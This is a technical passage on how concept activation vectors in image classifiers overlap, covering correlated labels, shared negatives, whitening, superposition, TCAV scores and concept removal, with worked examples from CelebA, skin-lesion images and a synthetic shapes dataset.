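The correction assumes that the errors in the two vectors are independent, but they are not if both vectors come from the same images. Every CelebA photograph has all 40 labels. Randomly shuffling these sets of labels among the photographs, with each set kept intact, would make the resulting vectors pure noise. The expected cosine between any two of them would still be roughly the correlation between their labels, because correlated labels sort the photographs into similar groups. Noise alone could therefore produce blocks like those in the CelebA matrix when the sample is small. The effect is minor in large samples because the errors are short compared with the true vectors.

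Scherbakov and colleagues checked whether neighbouring concepts were really distinct by computing one concept's vector from the first half of the images and the other's from the second half, which avoids shared errors. For every concept in three models, the separation from its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise, even for warmth and empathy, which had a cosine of 0.943.

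Nicolson and colleagues use a related precaution for image classifiers. They train 30 vectors per concept with different random negatives, and each entry in their matrix is an average over pairs of vectors that do not share negatives. The diagonal, which would otherwise contain only ones, shows how well repeated runs for the same concept agree. However, all 30 runs use the same positive images, so the diagonal does not include the noise from having only a few of them.

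### The angle depends on the units

Cosine similarity treats a unit of change in one channel as equivalent to a unit in any other. Suppose two pattern-CAVs are (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. Doubling all activations in the second channel changes the vectors to (2, 2) and (2, −2), which are orthogonal. Quadrupling the activations instead gives (2, 4) and (2, −4), with a cosine of −0.6.

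The network can compute exactly the same outputs in all three cases. In VGG16, one can double a filter's weights and bias and then halve the weights that the next layer applies to that channel. The two changes cancel in the output, but the angles between concept vectors differ. Pahde and colleagues describe the pattern-CAV as invariant under feature scaling, but this only means that the vector still describes the concept's effect in the new units, not that the angle between two concepts stays the same.

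Whitening changes the angles further. It multiplies the centred activations by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, so that every entry has a variance of 1 and no two entries correlate. In the four invented photographs from the previous section, a beard changed the activation by (0, 2) and bright lighting changed it by (2, 1). The cosine between these two vectors is 0.45 before whitening and 0 after.

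The zero reflects the choice of photographs. There is one bright and one dim photograph in each group, so beards and lighting are uncorrelated. More generally, suppose a linear function of the activations reproduces each label exactly, so that t₁ = w₁ · z + b₁ and t₂ = w₂ · z + b₂. The pattern-CAVs are then proportional to Σw₁ and Σw₂, and whitening turns these into Σ^(1/2)w₁ and Σ^(1/2)w₂. Their dot product is

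$$w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2 = \operatorname{cov}(t_1, t_2) ,$$

and their squared lengths are, by the same calculation, the variances of the two labels. The cosine between the whitened vectors is thus exactly the correlation between the labels.

When there are more activation entries than images, such linear functions almost always exist, even for random labels. Whitening 25,088 entries using a few thousand photographs therefore gives the correlations between the labels, regardless of what the network has learned, so a near-zero cosine after whitening is weak evidence that the network represents two concepts separately.

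Anyone who reports angles between concept vectors should also state how they scaled the activations. If the vectors are for steering, the unscaled activations are the natural choice, because the experimenter will change those.

### Entanglement as a response to another concept

Nicolson and colleagues define entanglement without using angles. A CAV v₁ for one concept is entangled with a second concept if

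$$a^+ \cdot v_1 > a^- \cdot v_1$$

for every activation a⁺ from the second concept's positive images and every activation a⁻ from its negative images. For example, a beard vector is entangled with neckties if it gives every photograph with a necktie a higher score than every photograph without one.

Read literally, this requires an AUROC of 1, which most CAVs would not reach even for their own concept, given the usual accuracy of CAV classifiers. In practice, Nicolson and colleagues compare distributions of scores. A convenient graded version is the AUROC of one concept's vector on the other concept's images. It is 0.5 if the other concept does not affect the vector's scores, and below 0.5 if it lowers them.

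They tested the idea on Elements, their collection of generated images of simple shapes, using a separate network for each of three versions. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shapes were. In the first version, the vector for "red" gave images of triangles about the same scores as random images. In the second and third, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" both gave higher scores to images of red shapes and images of triangles than to random images.

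One concept's vector can respond strongly to images of another concept even when the reverse is not true. The cosine between two vectors cannot show this asymmetry because it is the same in either order. In the second version, every red shape is a triangle, but many triangles are not red. A vector that detected triangles perfectly would therefore give the highest possible scores to images of red shapes, while a vector that detected red perfectly would respond to only some of the triangles.

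For pattern-CAVs, the two definitions are closely related. The second concept's vector is v₂ = m₊ − m₋, the difference between its group means, so the average difference between the scores that v₁ gives to the two groups is

$$v_1 \cdot m_+ - v_1 \cdot m_- = v_1 \cdot v_2 .$$

On the images used to compute v₂, this difference is zero exactly when the vectors are orthogonal, and otherwise has the same sign as the cosine. But AUROC also depends on how much the scores vary within each group. Suppose the second concept has negatives at (0, 0) and (0, 2) and positives at (1, 10) and (1, 12), so that v₂ = (1, 10). Its cosine with v₁ = (1, 0) is only 0.10. Yet both positives score 1 on v₁ and both negatives score 0, which satisfies even the strict definition.

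The disagreement can also go the other way, especially with filter-CAVs. In the four photographs, these are (−1, 2) for beards and (1, 0) for bright lighting. Counting ties as half, the results are:

| Method | Beard vector | Lighting vector | Cosine | AUROC of beard vector for lighting | AUROC of lighting vector for beards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-CAV | (0, 2) | (2, 1) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
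| Filter-CAV | (−1, 2) | (1, 0) | −0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The filter-CAVs are as far from orthogonal as the pattern-CAVs, but neither filter-CAV responds to the other's concept. They point in partly opposite directions because each one cancels the other concept's effect on the activations. The orthogonality score ignores the sign, so it is the same for both rows of the table.

The two measures can also disagree after the vectors have been adjusted to be orthogonal. An adjusted vector is no longer a difference between group means, so even if two adjusted vectors have a cosine of zero, either may still respond to images of the other's concept.

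Finally, the response depends on the test images. Even a vector that detected only beards, and detected them perfectly, would tend to score CelebA photographs with neckties higher than those without, because the people wearing neckties more often have beards. *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out more generally that methods which analyse one concept at a time credit whatever two concepts share to both. Testing whether the beard vector responds to the necktie itself requires comparing photographs that differ only in the necktie.

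## Finding out why two concept directions overlap

Suppose the beard and necktie vectors from one layer have a cosine of 0.6, far above chance level. The overlap could come from the probe dataset, if bearded people in it wear neckties more often than other people do. It could come from the negative examples, if the researcher used the same set for both vectors. Or the network may respond to beards and neckties in similar ways. A cosine matrix looks much the same in all three cases, so each possibility needs its own test.

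### Correlated labels

A small model shows how much overlap correlated labels can cause by themselves. The derivation is made here from the formulas for the two kinds of vector and isn't a published result. Let t₁ be +1 for a photograph with a beard and −1 for one without, let t₂ do the same for neckties, and let the activation be

$$z = t_1 s_1 + t_2 s_2 + \varepsilon .$$

The vectors s₁ and s₂ are the network's own directions for beards and neckties. They have length 1 and are orthogonal, so this network represents the two concepts separately. The noise ε has variance σ² in every direction and is independent of the labels. Beards appear in half the photographs, and so do neckties, and the two labels have a correlation of ρ. For example, ρ = 0.5 means that 75% of the people with beards wear a necktie, compared with 25% of those without beards.

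The pattern-CAV is the covariance of activation and label divided by the variance of the label, which is 1 here. The beard label has a covariance of 1 with itself, ρ with the necktie label and 0 with the noise. The two pattern-CAVs are therefore

$$v_1 = s_1 + \rho s_2, \qquad v_2 = \rho s_1 + s_2 .$$

Their dot product is 2ρ and each has a squared length of 1 + ρ², so

$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{2\rho}{1 + \rho^2} .$$

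With a label correlation of ρ = 0.5, the cosine is 0.8, even though the network's directions are at right angles. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would not change this. A label correlation of only 1/3 is enough to produce the cosine of 0.6 from the opening example.

An unpenalised least-squares filter multiplies the same covariances by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. In coordinates along s₁ and s₂, this gives

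$$w_1 \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1+\sigma^2 & \rho \\ \rho & 1+\sigma^2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ \rho \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 + \sigma^2 - \rho^2 \\ \rho\sigma^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and w₂ has the same two entries in reverse order. Without noise the second entry of w₁ is zero, so the filter recovers s₁ exactly. With ρ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, the filters point along (1.75, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.75), and their cosine is 0.53.

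| Label correlation ρ | Pattern-CAVs | Filters, σ² = 0 | Filters, σ² = 0.1 | Filters, σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.87 |

With n photographs, a ridge penalty of strength λ affects the filter's direction in the same way as extra noise with variance λ/n. A strongly penalised filter therefore overlaps almost as much as a pattern-CAV.

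This reverses the usual advantage of pattern-CAVs. In Pahde and colleagues' simulations, the distractors were independent of the concept label, so they cancelled in the difference of means. Here the necktie distractor doesn't cancel, because the bearded group contains more neckties. The pattern-CAV can't correct for that, since it relates each entry of the activation to the beard label alone. Least squares uses all the entries together and can subtract the part that neckties contribute. In real activations, uneven noise can tilt the filter at the same time as correlated labels tilt the pattern-CAV.

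The two concept vectors aren't always equally distorted. Suppose a beard changes the activations three times as much as a necktie does, and ρ is 0.5. The beard vector is then 3s₁ + 0.5s₂, which has a cosine of 0.99 with the beard direction. The necktie vector is 1.5s₁ + s₂, which has a larger beard component than necktie component and a cosine of only 0.55 with the necktie direction. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.91, but you can't tell from that value that one of them is nearly right.

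If the network's directions have a cosine of c instead of 0, the pattern-CAVs have a cosine of

$$\frac{k + c}{1 + kc}, \qquad k = \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho^2},$$

provided both concepts have equal strength. Solving for c gives a rough idea of how much overlap the labels leave unexplained. For a measured cosine of 0.6, c would be 0.28 if ρ were 0.2, and −0.38 if ρ were 0.5.

### Rebalancing the examples

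A more direct test is to remove the correlation from the probe dataset and compute the vectors again. With ρ = 0.5, a set of 1,000 photographs would include 375 with both a beard and a necktie, 375 with neither, 125 with only a beard, and 125 with only a necktie. Keeping 125 of each kind makes the labels uncorrelated, and the pattern-CAVs in the model then point along s₁ and s₂. The added noise from a smaller sample also lowers the cosine, so the fair comparison is with vectors computed from 500 photographs in the original proportions.

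Keeping all 1,000 photographs wastes less data. The researcher subtracts the mean of the unbearded faces from the mean of the bearded faces among people with neckties, does the same among people without neckties, and averages the two results. If the noise is equal in all four groups, this average is as precise as a vector from 750 photographs split evenly among the groups.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recommend drawing all the samples for a CAV from a single class. They compare methods for stopping an image classifier from relying on a shortcut. One of their classifiers separates smiling from unsmiling CelebA faces, and most of the smiling faces carry a bolder watermark. A researcher following their advice would compute the watermark vector from smiling faces only, some with a bold watermark and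 some with a faint one. Smiling is then the same in both groups, so it cannot affect the vector. The advice applies to both filters and pattern-CAVs. Delzer and Bender warn that if the samples came from mixed classes, a pattern-CAV would point along a mixture of the watermark and the features that define the class.

The two-concept model supports them. If every photograph shows a necktie, t₂ is constant and has no covariance with the beard label, so the pattern-CAV is parallel to s₁ for any ρ. The filter also benefits, unless there is no noise.

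The single class must contain enough images with and without the concept, and both groups must be representative of the class. If the concept and class are strongly correlated, one group may have very few images. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) instead uses the same number of images from every class in each part of the concept set. This also removes the correlation between concept and class, and it keeps the vector from describing the concept in only one class.

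The choice of class matters because restricting the photographs to one class can remove a correlation between two labels or create one. Suppose that half the photographs show men, that half the men have beards and half wear neckties, independently of each other, and that no woman has either. The beard and necktie labels have a correlation of 1/3 in the whole dataset and none among the men, so using only men solves the problem. But in a class made up of the photographs with a beard or a necktie, everyone without a beard has a necktie. If the two labels were balanced and uncorrelated in the full dataset, their correlation within this class would be −0.5.

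Rebalancing two labels does not rule out every effect of the data either. With more than two concepts, each pattern-CAV in the model is a sum of all the concept directions, weighted by the label correlations. Suppose beards and neckties are uncorrelated after the rebalancing, but each still has a correlation of 0.5 with being male. The beard vector is then the beard direction plus half the male direction, the necktie vector is the necktie direction plus half the male direction, and the cosine between the two vectors is 0.2. An unlabelled attribute can cause the same overlap, and rebalancing the existing labels will not reveal it.

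### Shared negatives

A CAV points from the activations of the negatives to those of the positives, which is why Walker calls it a relative vector. Two CAVs with the same negatives start from the same place, and this alone makes them similar.

In the earlier example of a chance baseline, two vectors from random images had a cosine of about 0.5 because they shared a set of negatives as large as each set of positives. The same setting gives a formula for other sizes. Measure all activations from the overall mean, and let T be the sum of the variances of their entries. The mean of n₊ positives then has an average squared length of T/n₊, and the mean of n₀ negatives has one of T/n₀. With m₁ and m₂ for the means of the positives and m₀ for the mean of the negatives, the dot product of the two vectors is

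$$(m_1 - m_0)\cdot(m_2 - m_0) = m_1 \cdot m_2 - m_1 \cdot m_0 - m_0 \cdot m_2 + \|m_0\|^2 .$$

The first three terms average to zero because the three sets are independent. Only the last remains, with an average of T/n₀. Each vector has an average squared length of T/n₊ + T/n₀, so

$$\cos \approx \frac{1/n_0}{1/n_+ + 1/n_0} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_0} .$$

Equal numbers of positives and negatives again give a cosine of 0.5, and ten times as many negatives as positives give 0.09. The approximation is close if the activations vary in many directions. Using separate negatives for each vector removes the effect, so one can test for it by drawing new negatives for one of the two vectors and seeing whether the cosine falls.

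Drawing new negatives from the same source won't help if the negatives differ systematically from both sets of positives. If the beard and necktie images come from CelebA and the negatives are varied ImageNet photographs, both vectors will contain whatever distinguishes a face from everything else. The remedy is to use a different kind of negative, such as other CelebA faces.

### Opposed concepts that looked alike

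Nicolson and colleagues came across the problem while checking an earlier application of CAVs to skin cancer. The original dataset wasn't public, so they built a similar experiment using their melanoma classifier, the ResNet50 retrained on the ISIC 2019 skin images, which had a validation AUROC of 0.91. They took their concepts from derm7pt, in which experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts. The structures these describe, such as streaks or blood vessels, can be regular, irregular or absent. The team added labels for dark corners, dark borders and rulers, features of the photographs that might mislead the network. They used 70 images and trained 30 vectors per concept.

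Accuracies for the clinical concepts were 50 to 65% with random negatives and 60 to 75% with images labelled "absent", compared with 80 to 90% for corners, borders and rulers. The team suspects that the clinical concepts are harder.

They had expected the vectors for "regular" and "irregular" versions of the same structure to be opposed, or at least less similar to each other than to the vectors for other concepts. With the "absent" negatives, the two were often more similar to each other instead. The vector for regular vascular structures had a negative or zero cosine with every concept except irregular vascular structures, where it was 0.11. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

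A cosine of 0.11 is small, and it stands out only because of what the researchers expected and the lower values for other pairs. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that opposed concepts resembled each other because they shared their negatives. They cite *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), which computed vectors for 32 concepts from two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The two vectors for a concept were generally not very similar, although both predicted it well. This shows that the choice of images matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives.

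A calculation that the team did not make shows how the negatives could have this effect even without noise. Suppose the mean activations for regular, irregular and absent structures are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The vectors from the "absent" mean to the "regular" and "irregular" means are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), with a cosine of 0.5. If the three labels are equally common, the mean of random images is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). In the same network, the vectors from this mean are (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), with a cosine of −0.5.

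On this account, the two vectors are similar because regular and irregular blood vessels are both blood vessels, and the "absent" images have none. Splitting the "absent" images into two sets, one for each vector, would show whether the overlap comes from the presence of blood vessels or from noise in the shared negatives, since only the noise overlap would vanish. The calculation applies to differences of means, but the vectors in the study came from classifiers. The calculation also depends on how common the labels are, because random negatives behave much like "absent" ones if most skin images lack the structure.

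Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could support an interpretation. The vectors from random negatives detected their concepts too poorly, and those from "absent" negatives did not seem to represent the concepts in their labels. The team reached this conclusion even though the TCAV scores looked sensible. Many scores were consistent across layers with either kind of negative, and the irregular structures had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The team considered the vectors for dark corners and rulers usable, but found the evidence about the network weak or inconclusive.

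### Overlap in the network itself

If an overlap survives balanced labels and separate negatives, the network may really represent the two concepts in similar directions. One possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Some of the features must then overlap, because a space with m dimensions has at most m mutually orthogonal directions. Reading one feature along its direction also picks up part of the features that overlap with it, which is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on superposition, much of which builds on a 2022 report by Elhage and colleagues.

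Interference does little harm if features are rare and the network can apply a non-linear function. Two non-negative features, f₁ and f₂, can share one dimension if the network stores f₁ − f₂. Replacing negative results with zero recovers f₁, and doing the same to f₂ − f₁ recovers f₂. This fails only when both features are present at once. Shi and colleagues report that the unexplained share of the variance approaches zero as the features become rarer, whereas a linear method always leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Convolutional networks routinely set negative sums to zero, so the directions of two unrelated concepts could in principle have a cosine near −1 simply because the concepts rarely occur together.

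A lack of space does not force such large overlaps, however. For d directions in m dimensions, the squared cosines in the full cosine matrix add up to at least d²/m. Removing the d ones on the diagonal and averaging over the other entries gives

$$\text{mean } \cos^2 \ge \frac{d - m}{m(d-1)} .$$

Three directions in a plane must have a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.5, which they reach when they are 120 degrees apart. In 512 dimensions this minimum never exceeds 1/√512, or 0.044, however many features there are. A cosine of 0.6 between the beard and necktie directions therefore needs another explanation, unless the network uses far fewer dimensions than the layer has. Overlaps also depend on how angles are measured, and *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the same point about superposition. However, no change of units allows more than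 m orthogonal directions in m dimensions.

One such explanation is that overlap can be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. They used small models of text and synthetic data, not image classifiers. The text model's input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage. With 200 dimensions, the model placed related words in clusters. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so overlap between their directions helps the model reconstruct both. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights, because shared directions allow smaller weights.

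In a simpler experiment, Prieto and colleagues gave an autoencoder 12 features, each correlated with its neighbours on a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the learned directions also formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposed pairs like the one that stores f₁ − f₂, and with twelve they were orthogonal. Correlated data can therefore make a network's own directions overlap, as well as the vectors that researchers compute from the data. Balancing the probe dataset afterwards does not remove overlap that the network learned during training.

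Some overlaps also come from the concepts themselves. A goatee is a kind of beard, so no photograph should show a goatee without a beard, and no set of examples can make the two labels independent. In the ImageNet vectors of Nicolson and colleagues, "field" was most similar to "grass" and "earth", which seems reasonable given what a field is. "Sidewalk" was close to "hedge", but that overlap may come more from the photographs than from the concepts, since many of the hedge photographs also showed a path or road.

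### Concepts that exclude each other

Nicolson and colleagues' negative cosines between colours are harder to attribute. They argue that a network which represents "red" as partly "not blue" has learned that an object has only one colour. But the labels could produce the same result by themselves. Take n equally common concepts, exactly one of which appears in each image, and let the network have an orthonormal direction for each. The pattern-CAV for one concept is its own direction minus the average of the others,

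$$v_i = s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_j ,$$

and the cosine between any two of these vectors is −1/(n − 1). That is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six.

Nicolson and colleagues observed a similar trend in Elements, their collection of generated shapes. The negative cosines were weaker in the standard version, which has six colours, than in the simple version, which has three. They too attribute this to the number of concepts in a group. The formula is only a rough guide here, because an Elements image contains four objects and can show several colours. Still, the negative cosines are not enough to show that the network itself has opposed directions for colours.

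Paired images don't settle this either, because a red shape can't become blue without ceasing to be red. If the alternative to both colours is grey, the changes from grey to red and from grey to blue both include the loss of grey. The cosine between these changes is +0.5 when the directions for the three colours are orthogonal. For mutually exclusive concepts, the angle always depends on the alternative, so anyone reporting the angle should name the alternative.

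### Does a network need orthogonal directions?

Another argument is that good networks should avoid overlap. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* examines what a network's final representation must look like for linear classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all of them. For example, a classifier trained on few images of unbearded people in neckties should still recognise both attributes correctly.

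The paper sets three conditions. Every combination of concepts must be classifiable, a classifier trained on any permitted set of combinations must classify all the others correctly, and its predicted probabilities must not depend on which permitted set was used. Given these conditions and a standard training method, the paper proves for yes-or-no concepts that the representation is a sum of one part per concept, and that changing different concepts moves the representation in orthogonal directions.

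Training leads to the boundary with the widest possible margin, and under the three conditions its weights for "beard" are parallel to the change that a beard causes. Adding a necktie must not alter the beard score, so the change that a necktie causes has a dot product of zero with those weights and is therefore orthogonal to the change that a beard causes. This result doesn't apply to different values of one concept, such as red and blue, so their directions can still be opposed.

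The proof makes demanding assumptions and covers two kinds of training set. In one, any selection of just over half of all attribute combinations must be enough, which for the 40 CelebA attributes means about 550 billion combinations. In the other, 41 combinations suffice, but 40 of them must differ from a common starting point in exactly one attribute. Both assume that every combination can exist, which is false for some, such as a goatee without a beard. The authors call the condition on the probabilities an idealisation. They also note that the theory keeps the network fixed and retrains only the classifiers, whereas real networks are usually trained once, on one dataset.

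The result also applies only to a layer that feeds directly into a linear classifier. The CelebA vectors of Erogullari and colleagues come from the last convolutional layer of VGG16, which has three fully connected layers after it. Their network learned only to recognise blond hair, so its task did not require distinguishing beards from neckties.

In pretrained image encoders, a sum of one part per concept accounted for 40 to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the representation, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Encoders that fitted this description better also did better on new combinations of concepts, but that correlation concerns the sum, not the angles between concept directions. The average cosine between different concepts, 0.09 to 0.12, is more relevant here because the main datasets contain the concepts in systematic combinations, which largely rules out correlated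 labels. This low cosine suggests that trained encoders can keep concepts nearly orthogonal, at least when the concepts are as independent as shape and position, but it doesn't show that a classifier trained on celebrity photographs does the same for beards and neckties.

### Measuring the network's directions with paired images

Researchers can use pairs of images that differ in a single concept to find out why two concept directions overlap in a particular network. In the two-concept model, adding a beard to a photograph changes the activation by 2s₁, whether or not the person wears a necktie. Pahde and colleagues used such pairs to test one vector at a time. To compare two concepts, a researcher can average the changes over a set of beard pairs and over a set of necktie pairs, then compute the cosine between the two averages. Correlated labels don't affect this cosine, because only one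 concept changes within each pair.

The two sets should use different photographs, so that the averages don't share quirks of the same images. Edited photographs also need a control, because the editing software may slightly blur the area around anything it inserts. Both averages would then contain the effect of the blur, and the concepts would look more similar than they are. Running the same software on photographs without adding either concept shows how large that effect is. Generated images avoid the problem, but they exist only for concepts that someone has built into the generator.

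Comparing four versions of some photographs is also useful: one with neither concept, two with one concept each, and one with both. If a beard changes the activations in a different direction when there is a necktie, no single vector describes the beard's effect, and the cosine is only an average over different situations.

Paired images can show that a network's directions overlap, but not why the network learned them that way. In one experiment, Erogullari and colleagues generated images of birds in which 70% of those with a given beak had a particular tail. They used this dataset both to train the networks and to compute the CAVs, so the correlation could affect both the networks' directions and the labels. Paired images would isolate the part of the overlap that lies in the network. To test whether the correlation caused that part, researchers would need to train a second network on birds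 whose beaks and tails vary independently, much as Nicolson and colleagues trained a separate network on each version of Elements.

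## What overlapping directions do to an interpretation

Someone who computes a beard vector usually wants to claim that it represents beards, that the network is sensitive to beards because the output rises when activations move along the vector, or that steering with the vector changes only the beard. If the beard vector overlaps with the necktie vector, all three claims can be false.

The two-concept model shows how far off an interpretation can be. In this model, beards change the activations along s₁ and neckties change them along s₂, which is at right angles to s₁. Each concept's label is +1 or −1. If the correlation between the labels is 0.5, then in coordinates along s₁ and s₂ the pattern-CAVs are v₁ = (1, 0.5) for beards and v₂ = (0.5, 1) for neckties. The calculations with this model are illustrations, not published results.

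A vector can detect its labeled concept perfectly and still contain something the label doesn't describe. Without noise, the beard vector gives a score of 1.5 to photographs with a beard and a necktie, 0.5 to those with only a beard, −0.5 to those with only a necktie, and −1.5 to those with neither. Every bearded face scores higher than every unbearded one, so the AUROC is 1, but a necktie still raises the score by 1, half as much as a beard does.

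### Sensitivity along a vector

To test whether a network uses a concept, Kim and colleagues look at what happens to the output when the activations move slightly along the concept's vector. Let g(x) be the activation for image x, and let hₖ be the part of the network that turns an activation into a score for class k. The directional derivative along a vector v is

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(g(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(g(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(g(x)) \cdot v .$$

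The gradient ∇hₖ lists how fast the class score changes with each entry of the activation. The TCAV score counts the images for which it is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images in class } k \text{ with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of images in class } k} .$$

The length of the vector affects the size of S(x) but not its sign, so it doesn't affect the TCAV score.

Random vectors also have TCAV scores, so a concept's score should be compared with theirs. Nicolson and colleagues compute a score for each of a concept's 30 vectors, and for vectors trained only on random images. They compare the two average scores with a Welch's t-test and treat the concept as meaningful if the p-value is below 0.01. The average for random vectors is often very close to 0.5.

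### An unused concept with a perfect score

Suppose a classifier responds only to neckties, and its output is s₂ · z. Its gradient is (0, 1) for every photograph. The derivative along the true beard direction is (0, 1) · (1, 0) = 0, as it should be. The derivative along the beard CAV is (0, 1) · (1, 0.5) = 0.5, which is positive for every photograph, so beards get a TCAV score of 1, the same as neckties.

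This classifier is linear, which is a special case. Nicolson and colleagues don't compute TCAV scores in layers with no non-linearity after them, because the gradient there is the same for every image and each vector's score can only be 0 or 1. But adding a non-linearity wouldn't necessarily change the score. If the output is any steadily increasing function of s₂ · z, the gradient is (0, q), where q varies between photographs but is always positive. The derivative along the beard CAV is then 0.5q, which is also always positive, so the score is still 1.

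Comparing the beard vectors with random vectors doesn't reveal the error either. Random vectors are about as likely to point away from neckties as towards them, so their scores average about 0.5, while well-estimated beard vectors all score 1. The test correctly shows that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is due to neckties.

More generally, if the gradient is (a, b), the derivative along the beard CAV is a + 0.5b, the sensitivity to beards plus half the sensitivity to neckties. If a = −0.3 and b = 1, the derivative is 0.2. A beard lowers this classifier's output, but the TCAV score for beards is still 1.

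This assumes that the overlap comes from the labels. If the network's own directions for beards and neckties overlap with a positive cosine, a beard does raise the output of the necktie classifier, because it moves the activation partly along s₂. A high TCAV score for beards is therefore an error if the overlap comes from the labels, but correct if it comes from the network.

### Counting signs

In the model, the derivative along the beard CAV equals the label correlation ρ. The TCAV score depends only on the derivative's sign, so it exaggerates small overlaps: a correlation of 0.05 gives a score of 1, and a correlation of −0.05 gives a score of 0. Using a filter-CAV instead may not change the result. With ρ = 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, the filter for beards is (1.75, 0.5). It contains less of the necktie direction than the pattern-CAV does, but the filter's score is also 1.

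Schnoor and colleagues propose a smoother count, α-TCAV, in which each image contributes Φ(αS(x)) instead of 0 or 1. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, so images with a derivative near zero count as about one half. The parameter α sets how steep the rise is, and a very large α gives the usual TCAV score.

Schnoor and colleagues aimed to reduce random fluctuation in TCAV scores, not to correct for overlap. If a concept has no effect on the output for some image, the estimated derivative is a small random number, equally likely to be positive or negative. More data makes the number smaller but leaves its sign random. The usual remedy, which goes back to Kim and colleagues, is to split the images into several batches, compute a vector from each, and average the TCAV scores. Schnoor and colleagues instead recommend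 computing a single vector from all the images and smoothing its score.

α is chosen by estimating how much each image's derivative would vary if the researcher drew new images for the CAV. If τ is the standard deviation of that variation, the image contributes Φ(S(x)/τ). This is the probability that the true derivative is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior preference for any value. A flatter curve, Φ(S(x)/(τ√(s − 1))), has the same average as splitting the images into s batches, without a larger variance.

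For the necktie classifier, the scores for beards would be as follows if the estimated derivative happened to equal its true value:

| Label correlation ρ | Derivative along beard CAV | TCAV | Φ(S/τ), τ = 0.1 | Φ(S/τ), τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

Smoothing helps with the weak overlaps only while the vector is noisy. With a hundred times as many images, τ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the scores return to 0 and 1, because the derivative along the beard CAV is positive even when ρ = 0.05 and more data makes that more certain. Smoothing does not help with the strong overlap at either sample size.

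Schnoor and colleagues encountered this limit in an experiment with photographs of birds. They computed pattern-CAVs for ten attributes from 40, 160 or 400 images and tested them on ten species, using a ResNet-18 with a new non-linear classifier on top. They compared the results with two reference vectors for each attribute. The first was the difference between all images with the attribute and all images without it, which may partly represent species because some attributes are more common in some species. The second was the same difference computed within each species and then averaged over species.

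The variance of the class scores fell as the number of images grew, but for some of the smoothed methods, the error relative to the species-balanced reference rose slightly. Schnoor and colleagues explain that the systematic difference between the two directions becomes easier to see as the noise shrinks. They also found that smoothing hardly changed how the concepts ranked, and they state that it cannot remove this kind of confounding from the vector.

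### Removing one concept and damaging another

To suppress a concept, a researcher can subtract the part of an activation that lies along its CAV:

$$z' = z - \frac{z \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v .$$

The activation (0, 1) has a full necktie component and is halfway between bearded and unbearded. Its dot product with the beard CAV is 0.5, and the CAV's dot product with itself is 1.25, so the formula subtracts 0.4 × (1, 0.5) = (0.4, 0.2) and leaves (−0.4, 0.8). The activation had no beard component to remove, but the subtraction pushes it towards "no beard" and removes a fifth of its necktie component.

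For the four kinds of photograph in the model, the results are:

| Photograph | Activation | After removing the beard CAV | Necktie output before | Necktie output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard and necktie | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.4) | 1 | 0.4 |
| Necktie only | (−1, 1) | (−0.6, 1.2) | 1 | 1.2 |
| Beard only | (1, −1) | (0.6, −1.2) | −1 | −1.2 |
| Neither | (−1, −1) | (0.2, −0.4) | −1 | −0.4 |

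Removing the beard vector made the necktie classifier depend on beards. Before the removal, the classifier gave the same output for everyone with a necktie. Afterwards, it gave 0.4 for those with a beard and 1.2 for those without.

A researcher who compared only the mean activations of bearded and unbearded people after the removal would wrongly conclude that it had worked, because both means are (0, 0). Three quarters of the bearded people in the model wear neckties, so their mean is 0.75 × (−0.2, 0.4) + 0.25 × (0.6, −1.2) = (0, 0). Adding the CAV also has a side effect, since each addition of v₁ raises the necktie output by 0.5. Steering experiments on real images test for such changes in other concepts.

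### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues built the Elements dataset to study such errors in trained networks. Each image is 256 × 256 pixels and contains four objects that vary in colour, shape, texture, brightness, size and position. The simple version has three colours (red, green and blue), four shapes (square, circle, triangle and plus) and three textures (solid, spotted and striped). Every combination of two or three of these properties is a class, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", which makes 69 classes. An image belongs to every class that describes at least one of its objects.

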